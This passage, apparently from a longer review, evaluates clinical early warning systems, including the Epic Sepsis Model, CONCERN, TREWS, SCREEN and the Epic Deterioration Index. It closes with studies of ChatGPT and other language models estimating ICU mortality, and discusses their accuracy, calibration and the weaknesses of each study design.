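Epic disputed the 2021 findings, objecting that the Michigan researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. Epic also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, saying it would probably have identified them in live use.

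The argument about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed even more at a higher one. The low AUROC would have stayed the same. Michigan's own hospital committee had also chosen 6, which was within Epic's suggested range.

The disagreement was partly about what to compare the model with. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) compared it with the older SIRS criteria, a checklist of signs of inflammation. Many patients without sepsis also meet those criteria, including women in labour. The paper reported that the model identified more patients correctly with fewer alerts. Epic also pointed to researchers at University of Colorado Health, who had found the model more accurate than their existing early warning score. The Michigan researchers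 compared the model with what clinicians were already doing, which is a harder test and closer to what a hospital needs to know. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definitions, because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

Epic's strongest claim is that patients did better. Its clinicians named two health systems, Prisma and North Oaks, where sepsis mortality had improved. In the published Prisma study, Cull and colleagues (2023) compared patients before and after the alert was introduced and reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider the result highly prone to bias. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose more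 mild cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, and the hospital then also diagnoses 50 patients with milder sepsis, two of whom die, mortality drops from 20% to about 15% even though no lives were saved.

An earlier study by Burgin and others, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis didn't receive antibiotics any sooner with the model. Epic still maintains that studies in clinical settings have shown better outcomes, as reported in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026).

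### The second version and who uses it

Epic released a second version in November 2022. Like the Bern model, it combines many small decision trees. The developers chose 66 inputs from 900 candidates and replaced the billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own past patients, which should help with differences in patient mix.

It is less clear how far Epic has dealt with label leakage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the new version addressed earlier concerns about the method, and they list the use of antibiotics as an input among the first version's likely faults. But Dutta and colleagues report that the second version still uses medication administration as an input.

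The first version of the model has been replaced but is still in use. In May 2025 Epic reported that 125 healthcare organisations were using it and 78 the second version. By August 2025 the second version was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied first-version alerts in two Texas emergency departments during 2023, after the second version had come out.

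A meta-analysis found that sepsis models performed unevenly between sites. An Epic spokesperson replied, in comments to the journalist Anuja Vaidya, that most of the studies in the analysis concerned first-generation models and that the current version had passed an independent validation in four health systems.

### What independent evaluations found

Wong and colleagues validated the model on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters from 2023 to 2025 in four health systems, all of which had retrained it on their own data. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold in each system so that sensitivity was 60%.

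| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

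The second version was clearly better than the first, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% in the same health systems. An emergency department study that Currey and Tarabichi published in 2025 also found an improvement, with AUROCs of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. But the best threshold varied from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

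The last row of the table makes the sensitivity look worse. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

Testing a model while staff are receiving its alerts is also difficult because the alerts can affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection from cultures and antibiotics in the record. If a false alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small, though all four systems had already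 been using alerts from the old version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model in silent mode. They retrained it for Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, and followed 198,494 encounters in 2024. About two-thirds were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under Medicare's and 0.85 under the CDC's. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, so a hospital has to choose a definition before it can judge the model.

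In this study, the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 for scores from the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. Emergency department patients range from those with sprained ankles to those in septic shock, so they are fairly easy to rank by risk. Most ICU patients already have abnormal measurements or failing organs, so sepsis stands out less. A hospital that relied on the overall AUROC of 0.89 would overestimate the model's performance in its ICU.

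The researchers repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found much less evidence of leakage. With Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75 but the average PPV rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The two measures may have moved in opposite directions because the earlier cut-off changed which patients were compared, so the lactate result is hard to interpret. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 is far better than the first version's 0.47.

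False alerts remained common. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model flagged 21% of encounters and had a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 11%. No threshold raised the PPV above 50%. Dutta and colleagues warn that acting on the score alone could lead to overtreatment. A Nevada nurse recognised this risk when a sepsis alert from another hospital's system led to an order for fluids for a dialysis patient.

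### How early the warning comes

At that threshold, the median warning in Boston came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the four-system study, the medians ranged from about 2 to 10 hours. These warnings may still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes from eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition.

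But clinicians reading a vignette may act sooner than they would on a busy shift. Wong and colleagues compared the alerts with what staff actually did. Among the cases the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate. That could be early enough to help patients, but neither this study nor the one by Dutta's group measured the model's effect on deaths.

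### Repeated scores and muted alerts

Most of these AUROCs use one score per patient, usually the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much this can overstate performance in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the second version in silent mode, without retraining it, on 31,951 emergency and inpatient stays at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, and Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 produced six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

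The hourly method counts false alerts that the first method leaves out, such as one that a patient sets off days before developing sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The drop may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. also evaluated individual scores and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis in the next four to twelve hours, but they pooled the scores differently and had retrained the model.

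Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce alarm fatigue. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, but the PPV stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues tried the same interval, and the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the muting that follows blocks the alert that would have come in time. An eight-hour rule, unlike the Bern model's 30-minute one, could hide a patient's deterioration for most of a nursing shift, so a hospital needs to test the muting rule along with the model.

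## Warning systems tested for their effect on deaths

The accuracy figures for the Epic Sepsis Model do not show whether any patient survived because of an alert. A warning can prevent a death only if the system flags the patient, staff notice the flag and learn something new from it, and early treatment works better than late treatment. Each condition rules out some patients. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and a system flags 60 of them, but staff are already treating 40 of those 60. If staff reach 15 of the remaining 20 in time, and acting early saves one in five, the system prevents three deaths.

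Hospitals can't directly observe the deaths a warning system prevents, so researchers compare deaths among patients whose staff saw the warnings with deaths among patients whose staff didn't. They assign patients or whole wards at random so that the groups differ only in this respect. Few warning systems have had such a trial, and most of the trials took place outside ICUs.

### How CONCERN detects a nurse's worry

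One trial that included ICUs tested the warning system CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Nurses often notice small changes, such as blood pressure that recovers slowly after they turn the patient, before the vital signs are clearly abnormal. They check the patient more often and write more in the record. But other staff rarely look at those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which explains the idea behind CONCERN.

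CONCERN detects changes in nurses' behaviour. The supplement to Rossetti (2025), *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples. A nurse may take vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires them every six, or may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient whose heart rate is usually about 90 is now near 60. Checks at unusual times also count.

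The system was trained on the outcomes of 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. Every hour, it uses the past 24 hours of a patient's record to estimate the risk of deterioration in the next 24. It uses different models for different situations, such as when a patient has been in an ICU for five hours on a Friday night. Doctors and nurses see the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list when they log in. They can open it to see the reasons for the score and its recent trend, but the system never interrupts their work.

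The Epic Sepsis Model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, but doctors could receive alerts about what they already suspected. CONCERN makes one person's suspicion visible to the rest of the team. A doctor with thirty patients, for example, may not know that a nurse has been checking one of them every two hours. CONCERN's icon may add less in an ICU, where nurses have only one or two patients each and frequent checks are routine.

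### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at two health systems in the north-eastern US. A computer randomly assigned 74 units (53 acute care wards and 21 ICUs) either to show the system's icon or to continue as usual. Randomising whole units avoids asking a nurse to use the icon for some patients and ignore it for others. The trial lasted a year at each health system, starting in October 2020 at one and October 2021 at the other. Both groups had the same rules for calling for help.

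The analysis covered 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours. The table counts each stay once, under the first of the listed events. A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in two groups, so 0.64 means the death rate at any given time was about 36% lower with CONCERN. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
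|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Unplanned transfer to an ICU | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |

NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The average stay was 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 without. The adjusted ratio for length of stay was 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926), which means stays were 8.6% shorter, although the abstract reports 11.2%.

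Rossetti and colleagues think the extra ICU transfers helped patients, because staff moved them while there was still time to treat them. In a commentary on the trial, Peter Liu advises hospitals to add ICU capacity before adopting such a system. Although the increase was 25%, there were only about 15 unplanned transfers per 1,000 stays with CONCERN and 14 without. Staff at a hospital with few free ICU beds would still notice the extra patients.

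### What the death count leaves out

The five rows of the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay is counted in only one row. A patient who moved to an ICU unexpectedly and died there a week later is counted under transfers, and the death is missing from the top row. This could favour CONCERN, because its units transferred more patients.

The extra transfers probably don't explain most of the reduction in deaths in the CONCERN group. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected in that group and roughly 100 more transfers, so nearly all of those extra patients would have had to die for transfers to account for the whole difference. Comparing all hospital deaths, including those after a transfer, would settle the question.

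The exclusions could also have affected the result. The researchers left out patients in hospice or palliative care, and those with orders not to resuscitate or intubate, if the order came before any of the trial's outcomes. If a red icon led doctors to discuss a patient's wishes sooner, more dying patients in the CONCERN units would have received such orders and been left out of the count.

The groups also differed slightly by chance. The usual-care group had 12 of the 21 ICUs, and its patients had somewhat more long-term illness, with an average Charlson index of 3.5, compared with 3.1 in the other group. Adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the hazard ratio for death, from 0.636 to 0.644.

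The researchers had planned to compare whole units over time, as the published protocol describes, but switched to comparing individual stays because patients often moved between units with and without the icon. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Doctors who worked in both kinds of unit may also have changed how they treated usual-care patients, which would make the measured effect too small.

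The trial gives little information about alarm fatigue. The preprint doesn't report how many patients had a yellow or red icon, or how often staff opened the explanation. An icon on a list is less disruptive than a pager alert, but staff can learn to ignore it if too many patients have a red one.

### TREWS and the problem with prompt responses

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model trained on patient outcomes. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics. After adjustment for how patients presented and how ill they were, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose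 alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

All of the patients in the comparison had an alert, and they were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response, so the difference in deaths does not establish the effect of the software. Commentators have often treated it as if it did. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* attributes the relative difference to the algorithm in its headline, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

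How quickly a clinician confirms an alert depends on many things that also affect survival. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect on survival, but 15% of patients die when their alert comes on a well-staffed shift and 25% die when it comes on a short-staffed one. Suppose also that staff promptly confirm 80 of 100 alerts on well-staffed shifts and 40 of 100 on short-staffed ones.

| | Deaths, well-staffed shifts | Deaths, short-staffed shifts | All deaths |
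|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed promptly | 12 of 80 | 10 of 40 | 22 of 120 (18%) |
| Alert confirmed late or never | 3 of 20 | 15 of 60 | 18 of 80 (23%) |

Mortality is about four percentage points lower among patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly, even though the confirmation itself has no effect. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove it, because the third factor here is staffing. Confounding can also make a useful alert appear to have no benefit, if clinicians confirm the most obvious and severe cases first.

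The evidence on alert load is more encouraging. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 7 per 100. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. They had already seen the alert when they judged whether the patient had sepsis, so the 38% isn't an independent estimate of positive predictive value. The figures still suggest that staff found the alerts worth opening.

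### TREWS as a commercial product

Suchi Saria, who led the work at Johns Hopkins, founded Bayesian Health to develop and sell the technology. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the company's Sepsis Flagging Device for adults in emergency departments, wards and ICUs. The software uses 115 items from the patient's record and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". Clinicians must not rely on the flag alone. The company hasn't validated the device for children, maternity patients, patients within 90 minutes of surgery or trauma patients who are not yet stable.

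The FDA based the clearance on "substantial equivalence" to an earlier product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. That tool makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's device monitors patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Company officials call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But its inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, all of which can reflect a clinician's suspicion. Testing it only on data from before the first sign of treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's model, would show how much earlier it detects sepsis than clinicians do.

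MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* reports a newer result from MemorialCare, a health system that uses the product. Its representative James Leo says mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians engage with the flag. This comparison has the same weakness as the original study, because the clinicians who engage with the flag, and the patients whose flags they engage with, may differ from the rest.

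### SCREEN: a simple rule and a randomised start

Warnings can change what staff do without using machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which tested a simple rule and included 60,055 patients on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software alerted staff if a patient met two of three criteria: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower, or altered consciousness.

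The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the wards began without visible alerts and groups of wards switched them on at randomly assigned times until every ward had them. Before each switch, the software ran in silent mode, so the researchers could compare patients who met the same rule with and without a visible alert. Alerts appeared for 14.6% of patients in the periods when they were switched on, and would have appeared for 17.6% in the silent periods.

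After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93). In the 12 hours after an alert, staff were more likely to measure lactate and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. But patients in the screening periods had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new kidney replacement treatment and more *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. A hospital that adopts the alert therefore needs to track harm from additional treatment as well as deaths.

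The stepped-wedge design also has a weakness, because most patients with visible alerts came later in the trial and COVID-19 arrived partway through. The researchers adjusted for time, and the random order in which wards switched to visible alerts helps separate the alert's effect from changes that affected every hospital. The pandemic is harder to adjust for because it affected some wards much more than others.

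### The Epic Deterioration Index and before-and-after studies

The Epic Deterioration Index is a general warning score supplied with Epic's record software. It did poorly in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.808 and the lowest PPV of the six scores tested. Yet in July 2026 RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced that deaths among high-risk patients had fallen from 23.1% to 18.6% after it linked the score to its rapid response teams. The result came from a study by Thomas Nahass and colleagues of 23,132 high-risk adults at 11 hospitals.

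The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 variables (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). When the score is above 60, the system sends a message straight to the team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving ICU-level or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules limit repeat messages, but neither account includes the number of messages the teams received. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while ICU transfers didn't increase significantly.

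RWJBarnabas Health reports an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjustment for risk but gives no confidence interval. With so many patients, chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with earlier patients is a bigger problem, because anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed to the reduction. For example, a wave of infections may have ended, or the hospitals may have hired more nurses or moved more dying patients to hospices.

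The published figures show that the mix of patients changed. The drop from 23.1% to 18.6% is a 24% reduction in the odds, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Adjustment can only account for differences that the hospitals recorded and the researchers included in their model.

The patients who crossed the score of 60 may also have been different after the rollout. If trained nurses measured vital signs more often, they would have recorded more brief abnormalities, and some patients with milder illness would have crossed 60. Including these patients would lower the group's death rate even if the system prevented no deaths. The same bias may affect the Prisma sepsis study.

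Besides introducing the score, the hospitals trained staff and set up automatic calls, and the researchers think the benefit probably came from the combination. Even if the whole improvement was real, a hospital that installed only the score couldn't expect the same result.

Many claims that warning systems reduce deaths come from before-and-after comparisons, including the claim for COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model covered later. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (relative risk 0.81, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). Pooling narrows the interval but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share.

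### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Regression discontinuity can provide stronger evidence without randomising patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method to study alerts from the same Epic score on four general medical units at one academic hospital. If the alert threshold is 65, a patient who scores 66 is about as ill as one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore likely to come from the alert and the response to it.

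The outcome combined rapid response calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests. It was 10.4 percentage points less common among patients just above the threshold than among those just below it, with a wide 95% interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and patients with much higher scores may benefit more or less.

This study counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals wanted more of them. ICU transfers are just as ambiguous, because an extra transfer can be a timely rescue, an unnecessary move or a sign that the ward acted too late. Neither measure can replace counting deaths or measuring other outcomes that matter to patients.

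### Randomised trials inside intensive care

Few trials have tested AI warnings on ICU patients alone. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm*, randomised 142 adults in ICUs at UCSF. Six of the 67 patients monitored by the algorithm died (9%), compared with 16 of the 75 in the control group (21%). The average hospital stay was 10.3 days in the algorithm group and 13.0 days in the control group. With so few deaths, the true difference in mortality could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percentage points. Several of the researchers worked for Dascena, which made the algorithm.

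The best evidence from intensive care comes from newborns. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring in very low birth weight neonates* (Moorman et al., 2011) randomised 3,003 infants in nine neonatal ICUs. A statistical model estimated each infant's risk of sepsis from abnormal patterns in the heartbeat, and staff could see the score for half of the infants. Mortality was 8.1% among infants whose scores were visible and 10.2% among the others (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% interval 0.61 to 0.99). However, the improvement in the trial's main outcome, days alive without a ventilator, was not statistically significant. Premature infants also differ so much from adults that the result is weak evidence about adult ICUs.

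Trials elsewhere in the hospital show that a warning can save lives, but also that a trial can easily fail to show a benefit. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested warnings sent to doctors when software detected a high risk of death from a patient's ECG. Among 15,965 hospital patients, the hazard ratio for death within 90 days was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). A Thai trial in an emergency department measured how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% received them within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster antibiotics may save lives, but this result doesn't prove that the alert reduced deaths.

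BedsidePEWS, a score for children in hospital, didn't reduce deaths in a large randomised trial. Another trial assigned hospital beds to show or hide a display of each patient's changing risk, and found no improvement in its main outcome. Clinicians had moved 11% of the patients into or out of the beds with displays, often because they wanted sicker patients to have one. The researchers had to remove those patients from the analysis, which weakened the randomisation. ICU trials could easily have the same problem if staff come to trust a warning before anyone has shown that it works.

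An ICU trial would also have to be large to detect a realistic effect on deaths. If 8.1% of patients die in the unit, as in the data behind SOFA-2, and a warning system reduces deaths by 15%, a trial would need about 15,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it randomised whole units, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The planned BEACON trial in Bern, with 1,962 adults, could show whether warnings improve care or reduce organ failure, but it is probably too small to detect a 15% reduction in deaths.

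## General-purpose language models asked for a patient's risk of death

None of the warning systems in those trials used an LLM. The simplest way to use one in intensive care is to give it a patient's data and ask how likely the patient is to die. Researchers in Taiwan did this with ChatGPT in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026). Their patients were adults in ICUs with spontaneous intracerebral haemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the brain not caused by injury.

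### 435 patients with brain haemorrhage

The researchers had the records of 1,451 patients admitted to three hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In earlier work, they had used 1,016 of them to train a model with XGBoost, a decision-tree method similar to the Bern model's. They tested this model and ChatGPT on the other 435 patients, of whom 86 (19.7%) died in hospital. They tested ChatGPT through its website in March 2026, when it was running GPT-5.3 Instant, according to OpenAI's documentation.

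Both models received the same 18 items from each patient's ICU admission. Most described the state of the brain: pupil size and reaction to light, the strength of each limb, and the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye opening, speech and movement. Others covered oxygen, drugs to support blood pressure, brain drains, surgery, diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Neither model was given any notes or scan reports, so the test did not measure the ability to read free text, which is supposed to be an LLM's main advantage.

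ChatGPT had to give each patient a probability of death between 0.00 and 1.00. The researchers tried four ways of asking:

- Zero-shot prompting gave it only the instructions and the data.
- Few-shot prompting added examples of earlier patients whose outcome was known.
- Chain-of-thought prompting told it to reason in steps before answering.
- The last version combined the examples with the reasoning.

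In the table, the best threshold is the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | AUROC | Best threshold | Sensitivity there | Specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.16 | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.86 | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ChatGPT, examples | 0.861 | 0.86 | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning | 0.868 | 0.88 | 75.6% | 74.9% |
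| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.74 | 74.4% | 75.7% |

ChatGPT ranked the patients by risk of death well for a model with no training on the task, and changing the prompt's wording made little difference. XGBoost was still clearly better. At its best threshold, it would have flagged 71 of the 86 patients who died, along with 60 survivors. Zero-shot ChatGPT would have flagged 65 of the patients who died, along with 84 survivors.

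The researchers split their patients at random, which favoured XGBoost because it had trained on patients from the same three hospitals and the same years as the test patients. It would probably lose some of its lead at a new hospital.

### What a 50% risk meant

The best thresholds differ far more than the AUROCs. A doctor will probably read "0.5" as a 50% chance of death. The next table shows the patients each method would have flagged at that threshold. The counts come from the published sensitivities and specificities, so rounding could make them wrong by about one patient.

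| Method | Patients flagged | Died | Survived | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67 | 50 | 17 | 75% |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 237 | 83 | 154 | 35% |
| ChatGPT, examples | 301 | 85 | 216 | 28% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning | 200 | 77 | 123 | 39% |
| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 192 | 77 | 115 | 40% |

With the examples alone, ChatGPT put the risk of death at 50% or higher for more than two-thirds of the patients. Adding an instruction to reason cut the number flagged from 301 to 192, although the AUROC hardly changed. A unit that called a senior doctor for every flagged patient would have made over a third fewer calls with the edited prompt.

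The researchers didn't analyse calibration, and they warn against treating their results as direct evidence that it was poor. But their figures show that the zero-shot percentages were too high. If 237 patients each have a risk of at least 50%, at least about 119 of them should die, but only 83 did. The instructions asked ChatGPT for a "relative" likelihood of death, which may have led it to rank the patients instead of estimating each one's actual risk.

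Combining the two thresholds gives a rough picture of how the zero-shot estimates compared with what happened.

| ChatGPT's estimate | Patients | Deaths | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 198 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 50% to 85% | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| 86% or higher | 149 | 65 | 44% |

The death rate rises steeply from one row to the next, so the AUROC is good even though the estimated risks are far too high. A doctor could have used the estimates to decide whom to see first, but not to tell a family how likely the patient was to die.

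### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces a model's percentages with ones that fit the outcomes of real patients. A common method, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. A statistician chooses the values that best fit a group of patients whose outcomes are known. With a = −2 and b = 1, for example, a predicted risk of 86% becomes 45%, 50% becomes 12%, and 20% becomes 3%. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order of risk and the AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration could therefore have corrected ChatGPT's percentages but couldn't have closed the AUROC gap with XGBoost.

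Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, measured the effect on a neural network trained on patient outcomes to predict hospital death among adults still in an ICU 48 hours after admission. They trained it on patients from a Boston hospital in the public database MIMIC-IV, and showed it roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors to help it learn from the rarer deaths. As they expected, its raw predictions were much too high.

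They then applied the network to 54,696 stays at 205 other US hospitals and measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better. The raw predictions scored 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from giving every patient the average risk of 11.9%. The network still ranked patients by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. After recalibration on Boston patients, the Brier score fell to 0.088.

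Some error remained at the other hospitals, where the recalibrated predictions were still too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Uddin and colleagues conclude that a hospital would have to recalibrate the network on its own patients before using it. The AUROC was also lower than the 0.88 to 0.90 measured in Boston, and recalibration can't raise it.

For an LLM, the correction applies only to the exact prompt and model it was fitted to. In the Taiwanese test, a correction fitted to the prompt with examples (best threshold 0.86) would have been wrong for the prompt with examples and reasoning (0.74). The website also didn't show the exact version of the model, so nobody can be sure of repeating the test. A hospital would need a version that the supplier can't change without notice, and would have to recheck the calibration after every update or change to the prompt's wording.

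### Weaknesses of the Taiwanese test

The researchers submitted data on all 435 patients to ChatGPT in one table, and it returned the table with an added column of probabilities. The estimate for one patient could therefore have depended on the other patients in the table. It is also unclear whether the model estimated each patient's risk separately or applied one simple rule to every row. ICU staff would ask about one patient at a time and might get quite different figures.

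To keep the few-shot prompts short, the researchers included only patients who had died, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates. The number of survivors flagged at 0.5 rose from 154 to 216 when they added the examples, but we can't tell from this what a balanced set would have done. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) describes a more careful approach, in which software searches the earlier cases for ones to include in the prompt.

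The researchers also tried each prompt only once. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, so some of the difference between the prompts may have been chance. They also chose ChatGPT's best thresholds using the same patients on whom they reported the results, which makes its sensitivity and specificity look slightly better than they would be in new patients.

### Earlier and newer models

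Earlier LLMs did much worse at this kind of task. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on hospital records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV. Not all of the patients were in intensive care.

| Model | AUROC, Vanderbilt | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Brier score, Vanderbilt | Brier score, MIMIC-IV |
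|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally trained decision trees | 0.847 | 0.894 | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 | 0.251 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.060 |

GPT-3.5 was close to guessing on both sets of records, yet its Brier score in MIMIC-IV was far better than GPT-4's, probably because events were rare in that dataset. A model that gives nearly everyone a low risk will be close to the truth for most patients, even if it can't tell which ones are in danger. A Brier score should therefore be read alongside the AUROC and the Brier score from predicting the average risk for every patient.

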